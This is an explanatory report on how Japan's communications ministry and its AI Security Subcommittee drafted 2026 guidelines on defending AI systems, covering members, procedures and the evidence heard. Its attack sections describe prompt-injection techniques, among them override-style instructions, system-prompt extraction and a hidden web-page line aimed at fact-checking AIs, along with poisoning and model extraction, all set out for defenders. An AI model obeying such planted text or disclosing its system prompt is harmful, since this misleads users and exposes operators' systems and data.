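# How national governments produce security guidance for AI systems through advisory subcommittees

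## Security guidance for AI and the bodies that advise on it

In September 2025, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, 総務省) convened ten outside experts to examine how companies can protect AI systems from attack. The experts, named the AI Security Subcommittee (AIセキュリティ分科会, 2025), reported in December with a draft text for the ministry to adopt. After a public consultation, the ministry published its guidelines on 27 March 2026 (*Results of the public comment solicitation*, 2026).

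An advisory subcommittee studies one question and reports on it, but makes no decisions. Its parent body is a larger committee, which in Japan was the ministry's Cybersecurity Task Force. Officials serve as the subcommittee's secretariat, preparing the papers, drafting the text and running the meetings. Its terms of reference set out its purpose, questions, members and rules. The result is guidance, which is advice that a public body publishes and that does not bind anyone by itself. Other governments produce similar advice through different processes, and the process affects who has a say in the text.

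### What there is to secure

AI security is the protection of an AI system against attacks that leak its data, alter its behaviour or stop it working. MIC's *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (*Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI*, 2026) is based on those three harms and takes its wording from an evaluation guide by Japan's AI Safety Institute. Most of the ministry's document concerns systems that contain a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt.

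Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal procedures, and an employee asks how to claim a train fare. The LLM was not trained on the company's travel rules, so the system looks up the relevant documents and gives them to the model, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The prompt first passes through a guardrail, a filter outside the model that checks the model's inputs or outputs. (Some engineers also use the word for restraints inside the model, but the ministry uses it only for the outer filter.) The prompt then goes to the orchestrator, the software that passes data between the LLM, its document stores and the other systems it can use. The orchestrator searches the document store for passages about expenses and sends them to the LLM with the question. The LLM also works under a system prompt, standing text that sets its role and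 limits. Its answer goes back through the guardrail to the employee.

The system is vulnerable because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's questions and passages from stored files all as text, and has no certain way to determine which it should follow.

Prompt injection exploits this by making an LLM follow hostile instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions in. The techniques the ministry lists include telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, posing as a security researcher who needs malware, and hiding the request in Unicode character codes. Another technique disguises the forbidden task as a harmless one. For example, a user who asks the model to sort its system prompt into parts of speech may get the whole prompt back.

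In the indirect form, the attacker does not need to use the chatbot. Instead, they place hostile text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file in the document store. The ministry gives the example of a web page with a hidden line instructing any fact-checking AI to conclude that the page is true. A user who asks an LLM to check the page then receives a false claim as fact. A guardrail that inspects only what users type will miss the hostile text, which enters between the document store and the model.

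The damage depends largely on what the orchestrator is allowed to do. In the subcommittee's example, a user asks to delete every file on the machine, the LLM turns the request into a system command, and the orchestrator runs it. The command wipes the system if the orchestrator has administrator rights, but not if it has only the rights its task needs (the principle of least privilege). A request can also lead the orchestrator to run a database query that copies out or changes customer records.

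A denial-of-service attack slows, stops or runs up the cost of a system by giving it excessive work. The attacker may send a prompt that is unusually heavy to process, keep the model generating useless text, or make it call its tools repeatedly while the company that runs the chatbot pays the bill. The attacker may also flood the system with requests under one access key until the key reaches its usage limit and the service goes down for everyone.

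The ministry says it puts both attacks first because they can work through prompts alone. In its published replies to the consultation, it added that their impact is also large (MIC, 2026). The other attacks on LLMs take preparation or time.

In data poisoning, an attacker slips doctored material into the text a model learns from, either in its first training or in fine-tuning (later training for a particular task), so that certain prompts produce wrong answers. Fujitsu and Salesforce pointed out during the consultation that an attacker can also poison the document store, and the ministry added a footnote saying so. Several individuals objected to the word "attack" because artists use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade to spoil their pictures as training material, which these commenters called self-defence. The ministry replied that it was describing attacks in general terms and was not ruling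 on whether any particular act counts as one.

In a related attack, the attacker tampers with the LLM instead of the data, releases it to the public, and waits for a company to build it into a product.

Model extraction uses a model's outputs. Some systems can display the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or phrase. After "today", for example, a user might see 80 per cent for "weather", 15 per cent for "extreme heat" and 5 per cent for "typhoon". Someone who queries the model often enough and analyses these probabilities can build a similar model without paying to develop it, and may obtain confidential information contained in the original.

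The subcommittee covered further attacks in an annex on image-recognition AI. Faint noise added to a picture of a "closed to vehicles" road sign can make a model classify it as a speed limit of 100 km/h. Two other attacks reveal information about the training data. Membership inference uses a model's answers to work out which data it was trained on, and model inversion reconstructs an approximation of the training images.

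The classification of these attacks is not settled. Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop its safety rules altogether. The ministry's footnote on it quotes OWASP, a software-security non-profit, which classes it as a form of prompt injection, but Cisco told the ministry that the two are separate techniques. According to MIC's minutes of the first meeting, *AIセキュリティ分科会（第1回）議事要旨* (2025), Yu Arai of NTT Data Group gave the example of an AI tool that reads a proposed code change on GitHub and suggests corrections. He said experts would disagree about whether an attack through that channel is direct or indirect, because nobody has yet established best practice.

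### Security, safety and the use of AI in cyber attack

Japanese officials treat AI security as one part of AI safety, which they define to also include fairness, privacy and transparency, with the aim of reducing the social risks of AI. The distinction between security and safety came up at the first meeting, when Koki Wataoka of the model developer SB Intuitions raised the problem of "uncensored" models, which someone has retrained to help with weapons or crime. The chair, Tatsuya Mori, thought that such harmful output probably fell outside the guidelines, though he left the discussion open. Arai wanted a similar separation because an embarrassing answer from a chatbot and a break-in through the chatbot are different risks, and in many companies different departments handle them.

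Attacks and harmful output are hard to separate. The ministry's examples of prompt injection include getting a model to produce malware, which is harmful output obtained through an attack. During the consultation, one individual asked the ministry to name mass-produced disinformation as a security threat, and officials responded by citing their definition. Cisco complained that the same definition was too narrow and focused too much on leaks.

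AI can also be used to carry out attacks or defend against them. The security company Palo Alto Networks urged the ministry to promote the use of AI for defence as well as the protection of AI systems, since attackers now move at machine speed. The ministry noted the point for future policy but did not change the guidelines. Draft guidance in the United States is broader. The preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, released by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. Barbara Cuthill, one of its authors, argued that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three.

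In *CISOがおさえておきたいAIセキュリティの基本* (2026), a primer for chief information security officers, a working group of the Japan Network Security Association (JNSA) admits that its first discussions of AI security made no progress because members had no clear model to base them on. The group then distinguished protecting AI from using AI for protection, and both from AI safety, the misuse of AI, and cyber attacks that AI carries out itself. Two documents about "AI security" may therefore cover only some of the same topics.

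The same caution applies to the word "provider". In Japan's guidelines, an AI developer builds a model and an AI provider puts it into a system or service. At the first meeting, Mitsuaki Akiyama of NTT pointed out that under the European Union's AI Act, a company becomes a provider when it develops and releases a model. A company that Japan's guidelines call a developer may therefore be a provider under the Act.

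### Guidance, standards and law

A law imposes duties that the state can enforce. A technical standard sets out agreed requirements or methods, often precisely enough for someone to check a product against them. Companies choose whether to adopt a standard unless a law or contract requires it. Guidance is less demanding. The ministry presents its guidelines as examples of measures from which each organisation chooses what is reasonable for its circumstances, and says they are not meant to settle who is responsible for a given threat. In its replies to the consultation, it added that the guidelines create no penalties and no Japan-specific standard.

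Non-binding guidance may still have legal consequences. At the first meeting, Takayoshi Hojo, the practising lawyer among the ten members, asked whether the text would say that companies "should" take a measure or that it was "desirable". He warned that after an incident, a guideline can become a standard for deciding whether a company is liable. An official answered that the group was there to provide examples of technical measures and that legal duties would be difficult to set.

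A government has decent reasons to begin with guidance. A legal duty needs a stable description of what the company must do, and in AI security that description keeps changing. The ministry left AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own, out of the guidelines because it could not yet define their particular threats and remedies. It also concedes that no measure removes the threats completely, which makes a duty to prevent prompt injection close to meaningless. Guidance is easier to amend, and the ministry says it may issue supplements.

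The consumer advisers' association NACS disagreed in its submission on the draft, *「AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン（案）」に関する意見* (2026). It asked that developers and providers always carry out a minimum set of measures and that the government later make them compulsory. It argued that consumers cannot see how an AI system works, and so cannot protect themselves against leaks or impersonation. This is a serious objection because the guidelines are not addressed to consumers, who bear much of the harm. Waiting to make measures compulsory makes sense for defences specific to LLMs, which are still changing, but it makes less sense for ordinary precautions such as access control, which long predate chatbots and which the ministry itself calls necessary.

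### Four ways of producing guidance

In a closed expert subcommittee, a ministry picks a small group to study a question, and officials turn the group's advice into a final text. The subcommittee is "closed" because outsiders cannot join, though its meetings can still be public. Japan's AI Security Subcommittee is one example, and its terms of reference make meetings public in principle unless the chair decides otherwise.

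In open drafting, a standards agency's own staff write the guidance and publish early versions for anyone to criticise. People can take part from the first outline onwards without being appointed. NIST developed the Cyber AI Profile this way, with a concept paper in February 2025, a workshop in April, open meetings over the summer and then a 45-day comment period on the preliminary draft. More than 6,500 people joined the project's "community of interest". The Japanese consultation, on a nearly finished text, drew 52 submissions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because signing up to a community takes far less effort than writing a comment.

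A cyber-security agency can also write the guidance itself, with partner agencies contributing to the text or endorsing it. Officials who defend against attacks daily then write the guidance, and outside experts have no formal role. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, is an example. It covers an AI system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

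A formal standards committee works inside a standards body, where members negotiate a text and approve it under the body's rules. The result is a technical standard that companies and regulators in many countries can cite. One example is ISO/IEC 27090, from the two main international standards organisations. Cisco named it when it asked the Japanese ministry to align the guidelines with international work and spare global companies the cost of separate national rules.

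The bodies behind the four routes also borrow from one another. At the first meeting in Tokyo, an official said that the secretariat was already checking its work against NIST's framework and OWASP's lists. The subcommittee's final report summarizes both, as well as the British guidelines.

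## How a subcommittee gets its mandate, members and rules

Before Japan's AI Security Subcommittee first met, others had decided that there would be guidelines, which ministry would publish them, who should read them and when they were due. Those decisions took just over three months in the summer of 2025.

### From the cabinet to the first meeting

On 13 June 2025 the Japanese cabinet adopted its Priority Plan for the Realisation of a Digital Society, which assigns digital policies to ministries. Item 4-25 required the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) to write and publish a guideline on generative AI and security by 31 March 2026, the end of fiscal year 2025, and to update it during fiscal 2026. The item listed no other ministries as involved.

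On 27 June the Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, which is headed by the prime minister and includes every minister, adopted an annual plan called *Cybersecurity 2025*. Under the plan, the guideline would be for AI developers and providers and would cover risks including cyber attacks that misuse AI, which MIC had studied the year before. MIC's officials later narrowed the work to attacks on AI systems themselves.

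As quoted in the officials' proposal for the subcommittee, neither passage requires a group of experts. MIC could have written the guideline alone, but it has a standing body for such questions, the Cybersecurity Task Force. According to the task force's terms of reference, *「サイバーセキュリティタスクフォース」開催要綱*, the ministry's director-general for cybersecurity has convened it since January 2017. Its 17 members elect a chair, who may set up subcommittees and names their leaders. The terms cite no law as their basis, whereas federal advisory committees in the United States work under a statute.

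The task force meets rarely. It received the proposal on 1 September 2025, nineteen months after its previous meeting in January 2024, which MIC recorded in *サイバーセキュリティタスクフォース（第 46 回）議事要旨* (2024). The proposal was the last of four items in a two-hour session. It already contained the timetable, the observers, the scope, two sample threats with remedies, and the names of eight of the eventual ten members.

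MIC's *サイバーセキュリティタスクフォース（第 47 回）議事要旨* (2025) records comments from two members. Hideyuki Tokuda, president of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), noticed that the scope covered attacks that stop an AI system but not attacks that prevent people from stopping one. He suggested that most people would find the second kind more frightening. Koji Nakao, an adviser to the telecoms industry's security information-sharing group, recommended the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and offered the ministry a copy. The minutes record no reply and no vote, and under the terms the chair did not need a vote. The officials' November outline of the report still had the wording Tokuda had questioned.

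Earlier in the same session, Yu Arai of NTT Data Group had briefed the task force on AI. When a member asked whether governments could help prevent misuse, he replied that guides to secure development existed for ordinary software but not for generative AI, and that companies building generative AI into products needed one. The proposal under the next agenda item listed him as a member of the group that would do the work. The task force therefore heard the case for the project from someone already chosen to help carry it out, although a ministry has good reason to appoint a specialist it knows.

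The subcommittee met for the first time on 18 September. Officials presented the terms of reference, and the ministry's minutes record no comments on them.

### Which Japanese body does what

MIC's interest in the subject comes from its responsibility for communications networks. In slides for a cloud industry conference in November 2025, a ministry official explained that MIC handles telecommunications policy and oversees two groups of critical infrastructure, communications and local government. He argued that networks are also the infrastructure of cyberspace, so the ministry has a role in protecting society as a whole. MIC had already written similar guidance for cloud services. It issued security guidelines in 2014, revised them twice, and added a guideline on misconfigured settings in 2022.

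The National Cybersecurity Office, in the Cabinet Secretariat, coordinates the ministries and serves as secretariat to the Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters. It also handles the state's own response to attacks, which is very different from advising a company that runs a chatbot. At the September task force meeting, Shuhei Shoji, an official from the office, explained a new law under which the government will collect and share information about attacks. In an emergency, the police and other authorities may also act directly on a server used in an attack, in principle after an independent body approves.

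The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is closer to the subject, since it wrote the AI Guidelines for Business with MIC. The guidelines are Japan's general guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Security is one of their ten common principles, and the subcommittee had to turn that principle into technical measures. But METI's main concern is industrial strength. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, a presentation on competitiveness and AI safety, METI official Tsuruoka (鶴岡, 2025) began with Japan's digital trade deficit of 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. He then discussed GENIAC, a METI programme that has helped developers of generative AI obtain computing power and data since February 2024.

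The Digital Agency has its own guideline on generative AI, for officials who buy and use it in government. At the subcommittee's second meeting, Koki Wataoka of SB Intuitions asked how that guideline was supposed to relate to the subcommittee's. Keitaro Chikamori of the Digital Agency answered that buyers lack detailed knowledge of AI security and that his agency had not been able to discuss it closely when drafting, according to MIC's *AI セキュリティ分科会（第 2 回）議事要旨* (2025). The agency planned to collect points from the subcommittee's discussions and turn them into requirements for government systems. The experts' advice could therefore carry more weight inside the government than in the companies they were writing for.

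Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and several ministries and agencies take part in it. By March 2025 it had published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming (attacking a system to test it), as well as a list of known attacks and their effects. These publications described the threats and laid much of the groundwork for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which took on the remedies.

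That split may not last. On 19 December 2025 a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for a much stronger AISI in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). It wanted the institute to test frontier models before release and expand its cyber-security evaluations. An institute that tests defences on the newest models would be better placed than a communications ministry to advise on which defences work.

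All four of these bodies were observers, as were the Cabinet Office and the education ministry, which officials added after the September proposal. The Digital Agency and AISI attended all six meetings. METI, the education ministry and the National Cybersecurity Office missed the first, where members questioned the scope, and attended the other five. The Cabinet Office attended only the first two. Attending gives ministries a chance to spot contradictions between their documents early, as Wataoka's question did, but does not commit any of them to the result.

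### The rules and who benefits from them

The subcommittee's terms of reference ask what technical measures AI developers and providers should take against threats to AI, and how to make those measures widely known. This wording excludes legal duties, which are not technical measures, and customers, who are neither developers nor providers. MIC's 2022 cloud guideline, by contrast, has one part for suppliers and another for the businesses that use their services.

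The rest of the rules, which were not designed for AI, repeat almost word for word MIC's *「ICTサイバーセキュリティ政策分科会」開催要綱*, the rules of a subcommittee on general cyber-security policy that the same task force set up in February 2024. In July 2024, that earlier subcommittee put security risks from generative AI among the ministry's priorities, so the cabinet's order a year later probably confirmed work that MIC already wanted to do.

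The subcommittee's chair has most of the formal power. The chair of the task force, Atsuhiro Goto of the Institute of Information Security, appoints him. In 2024 Goto led the subcommittee himself under the same rule, but this time he named Tatsuya Mori, a Waseda University professor and task force member. Mori could call meetings, appoint a deputy, invite observers, summon outside witnesses, close a session and settle any procedure that the terms left open. These powers let the chair move the group quickly through its business and decide whose evidence it hears, and the members have no formal means of overruling him.

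In practice the officials had at least as much control of the agenda. The task force's secretariat is the office of the director-general who convenes it. That office prepared the scope paper for the first meeting. An official answered when Wataoka asked whether retrieval-augmented generation was included, and officials answered most of the later questions about what the guidelines could cover. A security company, Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, compiled the list of threats for them.

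The terms do not specify who writes the report, but a secretariat that prepares every meeting normally drafts it. The minutes of the fifth meeting, on 21 November, show that an official presented an outline in the secretariat's name, which already called the subcommittee's future report the "draft guidelines". The experts could correct and add to the text, but they started from the ministry's structure. This is practical because officials know what their ministry can publish and can keep the wording consistent with existing guidance. However, a member has to argue for any idea that does not fit the outline.

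Meetings, papers and summary minutes are public by default. The chair may withhold any papers or minutes, and papers may also stay private if publishing them would harm someone's interests. The published minutes name each speaker, so readers can see which member raised an objection and which official answered it.

The exceptions are few but important. Only members received the detailed account of threat cases at the first meeting and the results of practical tests of defences against system-prompt leaks at the second. There is a case for secrecy, because publishing a working attack would help attackers. But secrecy also prevented outside engineers from checking the test results, which are the best evidence that a recommended defence works.

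The terms contain no rules on voting, quorum, conflicts of interest or the balance of membership, and no procedure for a member who disagrees with the report. The rules therefore provide only for consensus, and a reader looking for dissent has to search the minutes.

### Ten members and the groups without a seat

The terms list the members in an annex but not who selects them. The officials appear to do so, since they wrote in the September proposal that they were still arranging for members from AI developers and providers. By 18 September they had added Wataoka and Masaaki Fukuda of Preferred Networks, and the secretariat's paper for the first meeting contained the complete list.

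| Member | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsuaki Akiyama | NTT | Senior researcher, social informatics laboratories |
| Yu Arai | NTT Data Group | Executive security analyst |
| Tomohisa Ishikawa | Tokio Marine Holdings | Cyber-security architect |
| Kana Shinoda | BLUE | Head of the company |
| Seira Hidano | KDDI Research | Security specialist |
| Masaaki Fukuda | Preferred Networks | Head of engineering |
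| Koki Wataoka | SB Intuitions | Leader of the responsible AI team |
| Tatsuya Mori (chair) | Waseda University | Professor |
| Takeshi Takahashi | NICT | Head of the AI security research centre |
| Takayoshi Hojo | Nishimura & Asahi | Partner, lawyer |

Seven of the ten members work for companies. Four of those seven work in the NTT, KDDI and SoftBank groups, whose parent companies are Japan's three largest telephone carriers and are regulated by MIC. SoftBank is the parent of SB Intuitions. NICT, the only public research institute represented, also comes under the ministry. MIC seems to have looked first among organisations it already knew. Shinoda and Mori sat on the parent task force, and Shinoda and Arai had served on the 2024 subcommittee.

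The group is strong on the questions in the terms. It combines people who build language models with people who defend corporate networks, and Ishikawa, who works for an insurer, could speak for a large company outside the technology industry. The chair is a professor and has no product to sell. The group has less expertise in other areas, with only one lawyer, who missed the third meeting according to MIC's *AI セキュリティ分科会（第 3 回）議事要旨* (2025). Hisamichi Okamura, a lawyer from the task force, attended all six meetings, though not as a member.

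No foreign cloud or model company had a seat, although many Japanese services run on these companies' systems. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services sent speakers from their Japanese companies to the fourth meeting, but witnesses answer questions for part of an afternoon and, unlike members, do not see every draft. NTT, SB Intuitions, Preferred Networks and NICT each employed a member and also gave evidence.

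Consumers, trade associations, small businesses, artists and the security companies that sell guardrails had no seat on the subcommittee either. The consumer advisers' association NACS had to wait for the public consultation to ask for things such as warnings to users, a help desk for problems and a way for people to save their chat histories. Four months earlier, the terms of reference had limited the subject to technical measures. None of the 14 organisations on the ministry's list of commenters employed a member of the subcommittee.

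A broader panel was possible, as the Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI strategy shows. It first met on 19 September, one day after the subcommittee. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025) lists the sixteen members who attended, including five university academics (among them a legal scholar) and people from advertising and electronics. Even that list includes no consumer organisation. A panel that broad suits a national strategy better than a discussion of how to stop prompt injection, but the subcommittee could have added one seat for people who use AI services without becoming unwieldy.

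### What the timetable allowed

The officials worked backwards from the cabinet's deadline of 31 March 2026. MIC needed time for a five-week public consultation, which began on 26 December, and for answering the comments. That left the subcommittee from September to December. It was due to meet about once a month but met six times in eleven weeks, and it considered the draft report at the sixth meeting on 5 December. The meetings were scheduled to last eleven and a half hours in total, including presentations by witnesses. MIC published the guidelines four days before the deadline.

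In eleven and a half hours, specialists can improve a list of known attacks and defences, but they cannot find out how well each defence works. When Mori asked at the first meeting about scoring threats by the damage they could do, an official replied that limited time would restrict how far the group could go. Fukuda wanted the government to develop evaluation criteria that companies could use, but officials left that for the future. Open drafting allows a group to circulate an early outline to outsiders, learn from their criticism and start again, but the schedule left no time for this.

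There was still a reason to work quickly, because companies were already putting language models into their products and would have had no official advice while they waited two more years for a better guideline. The cabinet's order to update the text in fiscal 2026 makes the short timetable easier to defend, if the update addresses the questions the first edition postponed. The subcommittee's terms give a starting month but no end date, so the ministry could call the same ten people back to write the update.

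## What the Japanese subcommittee examined and what it left out

The subcommittee heard evidence at all six meetings. Company witnesses took up most of the meetings in October and early November, and from 21 November the members also worked on the text.

| Meeting (2025) | Evidence and business |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Officials on scope; the security company Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions on threats |
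| 9 October | Digital Agency on its rules for buying AI; NTT on its work against prompt injection; Mitsui Bussan on cases and defences |
| 17 October | Rakuten and SB Intuitions on developers' defences; Mitsui Bussan on threats to developers |
| 4 November | Cybozu, Microsoft Japan, Preferred Networks and AWS Japan on providers' defences; a written survey of foreign guidance by Mitsui Bussan |
| 21 November | Officials' outline of the report; NICT on testing models; Mitsui Bussan on defences for LLMs and image classifiers |
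| 5 December | National Institute of Informatics (NII) on safety benchmarks; the draft report |

### Evidence from companies and researchers

The companies described their defences in some detail but had much less evidence of how well those defences worked. Rakuten builds its own guardrails and also lets its teams choose commercial ones. It adjusts them for each service because a travel booking, for example, may contain a place name that includes a banned word. Its staff also test the filters by hand, since strict filters make a service less useful. Yu Hirate, who builds Rakuten's guardrail models, told the third meeting that he found it hard to define a perfect result. His team goes through its logs of users' inputs and attacks one by one.

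Mitsuaki Akiyama of NTT asked the developers how they measured success. Koki Wataoka of SB Intuitions said they mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 prompts, and count how often the model gives a harmful answer. NTT had told the second meeting that it relied most on AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset from NII. Wataoka thought a benchmark could test direct prompt injection to some extent, because an attacker can write it as an ordinary sentence, but that indirect injection was very hard to capture this way.

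NII's own witness, Satoshi Sekine, also warned the sixth meeting that models now scored almost full marks on AnswerCarefully, so it no longer distinguished between them, and that it did not cover jailbreaking. He doubted that fixed datasets alone could measure cyber security. The members nevertheless listed AnswerCarefully in their final report as a useful way to check a model's safety. They also mentioned newer work at NII, including an online game called Ailbreak that had collected about 58,000 records of people attacking an LLM, 8,911 of them successful. A company that tests its system with AnswerCarefully could get a near-perfect score and still not know whether the system resists prompt injection.

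At the fourth meeting, the lawyer Takayoshi Hojo asked whether providers could see what an attacker had typed. Cybozu does not store customers' inputs or outputs and records only the reason for an error. AWS leaves prompt logging to customers. Microsoft looks for attacks on its system as a whole, while customers monitor their own areas of its cloud. Preferred Networks examines customer data only with prior consent.

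These arrangements protect privacy, but they make some attacks harder to detect. Wataoka had explained in October that defending against model inversion or membership inference requires assessing many queries from one user together, and so keeping a record of past queries. The subcommittee addressed this conflict in a footnote, accepting that the ability to keep audit logs, and the right to read them, would vary between systems.

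### The contractor's research

Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions did most of the background research. The company had briefed the ministry's earlier cyber-security subcommittee in May 2024. Its presentation, *LLMとセキュリティ* (*LLMs and Security*, 2024), sorted the risks into four groups by whether the model and its user were benign or malicious, and the last item on its agenda was preparing guidelines. In 2025 the company wrote seven of the published papers for the new subcommittee, at least one for each of the first five meetings. An official told the fifth meeting that the secretariat would use the last two papers as a basis for the report's annexes.

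The members spent much of their time reviewing this research and caught errors. One slide described an attacker sending a hostile email to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Wataoka pointed out that the attacker sends the email to a user, and the attack takes effect when Copilot searches that user's mailbox. Akiyama and Wataoka also questioned a suggestion to mark off parts of a system prompt with random strings so that attackers could not imitate the markers. The company agreed that nobody had established how much this helped, and the final annex uses plain labels instead.

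Seira Hidano of KDDI Research also influenced the annex about image classifiers. He objected that the company's paper recommended defensive distillation, an early defence that researchers had analysed long before and no longer considered a main one, and omitted others such as feature squeezing. The final annex drops distillation and describes a form of feature squeezing that compares the model's answers before and after reducing the number of colours in a picture.

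This peer review was useful, but the members were correcting one company's account of the field and had no second survey to compare it with. A threat that the company overlooked would reach the report only if one of the ten members happened to know about it.

### "Should" or "desirable"

The argument about wording began when Akiyama told the first meeting that companies would struggle with a long list of threats and needed some indication of which to tackle first. Hojo asked whether "priority" would mean how important a measure was or how easy it was to take. He wanted the guidelines to use "should" for anything a company absolutely had to do. He said the text could call every measure "desirable" if they were all on the same level, but he preferred some gradation so that readers would know what to do. He was concerned that the wording could affect liability after an incident.

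The official who replied offered examples rather than legal duties and did not choose between the two words. He suggested that priority could go to measures that were easy to take and greatly reduced the risk. The secretariat had already settled the main point in its opening paper for the same meeting, which described the planned content as examples of general measures.

The final report uses both of Hojo's words in passing, but not to grade its measures. It presents the defences specific to LLMs as measures that one "can list", and leaves each organisation to choose among them. It uses firmer language for ordinary precautions such as audit logs, limits on the number of requests and control of developers' access rights. Officials had suggested in the November outline that companies might consider these, but by December the text called them necessary. The wording therefore provides some gradation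 between old security practices and new ones, but it does not rank the new defences.

The members also gave companies a legal reason to follow the advice. They wrote that data leaked from a system with these measures could still meet one of the conditions for trade secret protection under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, if the data's owner had managed it properly. If a court can count the measures in a company's favour, it might also hold a failure to take them against a company, which is close to what Hojo had warned about.

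The same concern came up at the fifth meeting, when the subcommittee discussed whether to print sample system prompts. Akiyama feared that readers would paste them in without thinking. An official worried that companies would believe using the samples made them safe or freed them from liability. Tomohisa Ishikawa of Tokio Marine accepted the danger but thought newcomers needed examples, and Masaaki Fukuda of Preferred Networks agreed that practitioners wanted something to start from. Wataoka preferred short bullet points because the best wording in 2025 would soon be out of date. The chair, Tatsuya Mori, proposed something like pseudocode, which shows a programmer the idea without being a working program. The report follows his compromise by giving sample lines and noting repeatedly that they are only illustrations.

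### Language models first, image classifiers in an annex

At the first meeting, the officials proposed to concentrate on LLMs and include some material on image-recognition AI. Wataoka supported them. He thought that AI security ultimately required discussing every kind of AI, but that nobody could manage a discussion that broad, so it made sense to start with a narrow subject. The final report adds that companies are already using LLMs widely and that threats to them have begun to appear.

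The case for keeping image classifiers was less obvious and depended on vision-language models (VLMs), which are LLMs that accept pictures as well as text. Some attacks on older image classifiers also work on VLMs, so an account of the older systems might help people who build the newer ones. Mitsui Bussan told the third meeting that some defences also work for both, such as rounding the scores that a model gives with its answer.

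Mori and Hidano both asked what "image-recognition AI" covered. An official answered that it meant conventional machine learning. The final report specified convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect edges and lines first and whole objects later. Mori said that researchers had studied attacks on such systems for about ten years and had more or less settled on defences. Newer systems, including those for self-driving cars, use transformers, the design behind LLMs, and combine images with other data. Mori accepted that the guidelines would probably not cover these newer systems.

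Mori also disliked how the contractor had labelled each threat in its September list as a danger to LLMs, image classifiers or both. The list assigned model inversion to image classifiers alone, although researchers had also demonstrated it on LLMs and VLMs. A company with an LLM might therefore skip a threat that applied to it. When Hidano returned to the question in October, the contractor said it had found no case of the image attack working on an LLM by exactly the same principle. An attacker could instead try to obtain an LLM's training data through prompt injection.

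Fukuda objected more broadly to treating classifiers in isolation, and wanted the annex to discuss whole systems. A company that uses face recognition for security normally combines it with a password or a card, so fooling the classifier is not enough to let an intruder in. The published annex is mostly tables of attacks and defences, with a longer explanation of the road-sign example in *画像識別AI（CNN）に対する脅威と対策* (2025), the contractor's paper on image classifiers.

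Putting CNNs in an annex was a reasonable choice that kept the main text short. But the annex gives the most detail on a threat whose defences are already well known. Companies that build VLMs are the stated reason for including the annex, yet it warns them that defences for CNNs may not work for their models.

### Two main threats and three secondary ones

Yu Arai of NTT Data Group argued at the first meeting that prompt injection deserved the highest priority. He said that companies had built up their defences over more than 25 years, and that an LLM connected to their systems gave attackers a new way past those defences. Mori agreed that prompt injection, unlike model inversion, was a realistic threat. An official said that the group would concentrate on threats that were already well known.

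The contractor had included denial of service in the September list but left it out of its October paper on prompt injection. Akiyama objected that a provider had to plan for an attack that could shut down its service, and offered a classification of attacks he had written at NTT. The contractor agreed to include it. The officials' November outline listed it as the second main threat, under the name "sponge attack", meaning prompts that soak up computing power. The final report uses the wider term "denial of service" and adds attacks that run up costs or exhaust a usage limit.

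The case for giving data poisoning, tampered models and model extraction less space came mostly from developers. Wataoka told the third meeting that AI security had an unusually wide gap between the threats that had been described and the defences in use. He doubted that companies had complete defences against data poisoning, and saw a similar gap for model inversion and membership inference. Some of these attacks succeed only if the attacker is highly capable and determined, so developers tend to postpone defending against them without ever discussing priorities. Fukuda said that his company controlled its training data, but that it was hard to know how much more priority to give poisoning when nobody could say what harm would follow.

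Other members wanted these threats to receive more attention. Takeshi Takahashi of NICT mentioned an attack through model merging, in which a developer cheaply combines two trained models into a new one. He thought it did not fit AISI's diagram of threats. Mori added that companies increasingly take a model from outside and retrain it, so a danger can enter with the model. At the fifth meeting, Wataoka argued that developers have to deal with poisoning mainly during a model's first training, and that the report should recommend filtering the data as well as checking its reliability. Mori wanted at least a footnote on the new research Wataoka had cited. An official promised to consider how mature and practical the method was. The report's table of defences against poisoning still lists only checking the data's reliability, later safety training and filters on the output.

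### Testing the choice against the report's own criteria

The only reason the subcommittee gave for choosing prompt injection and denial of service as main threats was that an attacker can carry them out basically by entering a prompt, which makes them relatively likely. On the same page, it advised companies to judge threats by the size of the harm and the likelihood of the attack, two criteria it took from NIST's guide to risk assessment. Its stated reason covers only the ease of the attack, which is one part of likelihood, and leaves out the size of the harm.

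Even if only ease of attack is considered, the report's reason does not fit all the attacks. It fits direct prompt injection against a public chatbot well, but in the report's first worked example, a chatbot for employees, a direct attacker has to be inside the organisation. Indirect injection does not require the attacker to enter a prompt, but they have to plant text where the model will read it. That is a precondition, and the report separates data poisoning from the main threats because poisoning needs preconditions. Model extraction works through repeated queries. The November outline listed it among attacks that need preconditions, and the final version added a second ground, that the attacker needs persistent access to the model. But an attacker who exhausts a usage limit also has to send many requests.

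Hidano found a related inconsistency in November, when he asked why denial of service was a leading threat for LLMs but a minor one for image classifiers. An official explained that someone attacking a classifier first has to learn how it processes images. Hidano asked for a note explaining this to readers. The published annex instead lists denial of service among the attacks that are possible through input alone, and it describes only adversarial examples (images altered to fool the model) in detail.

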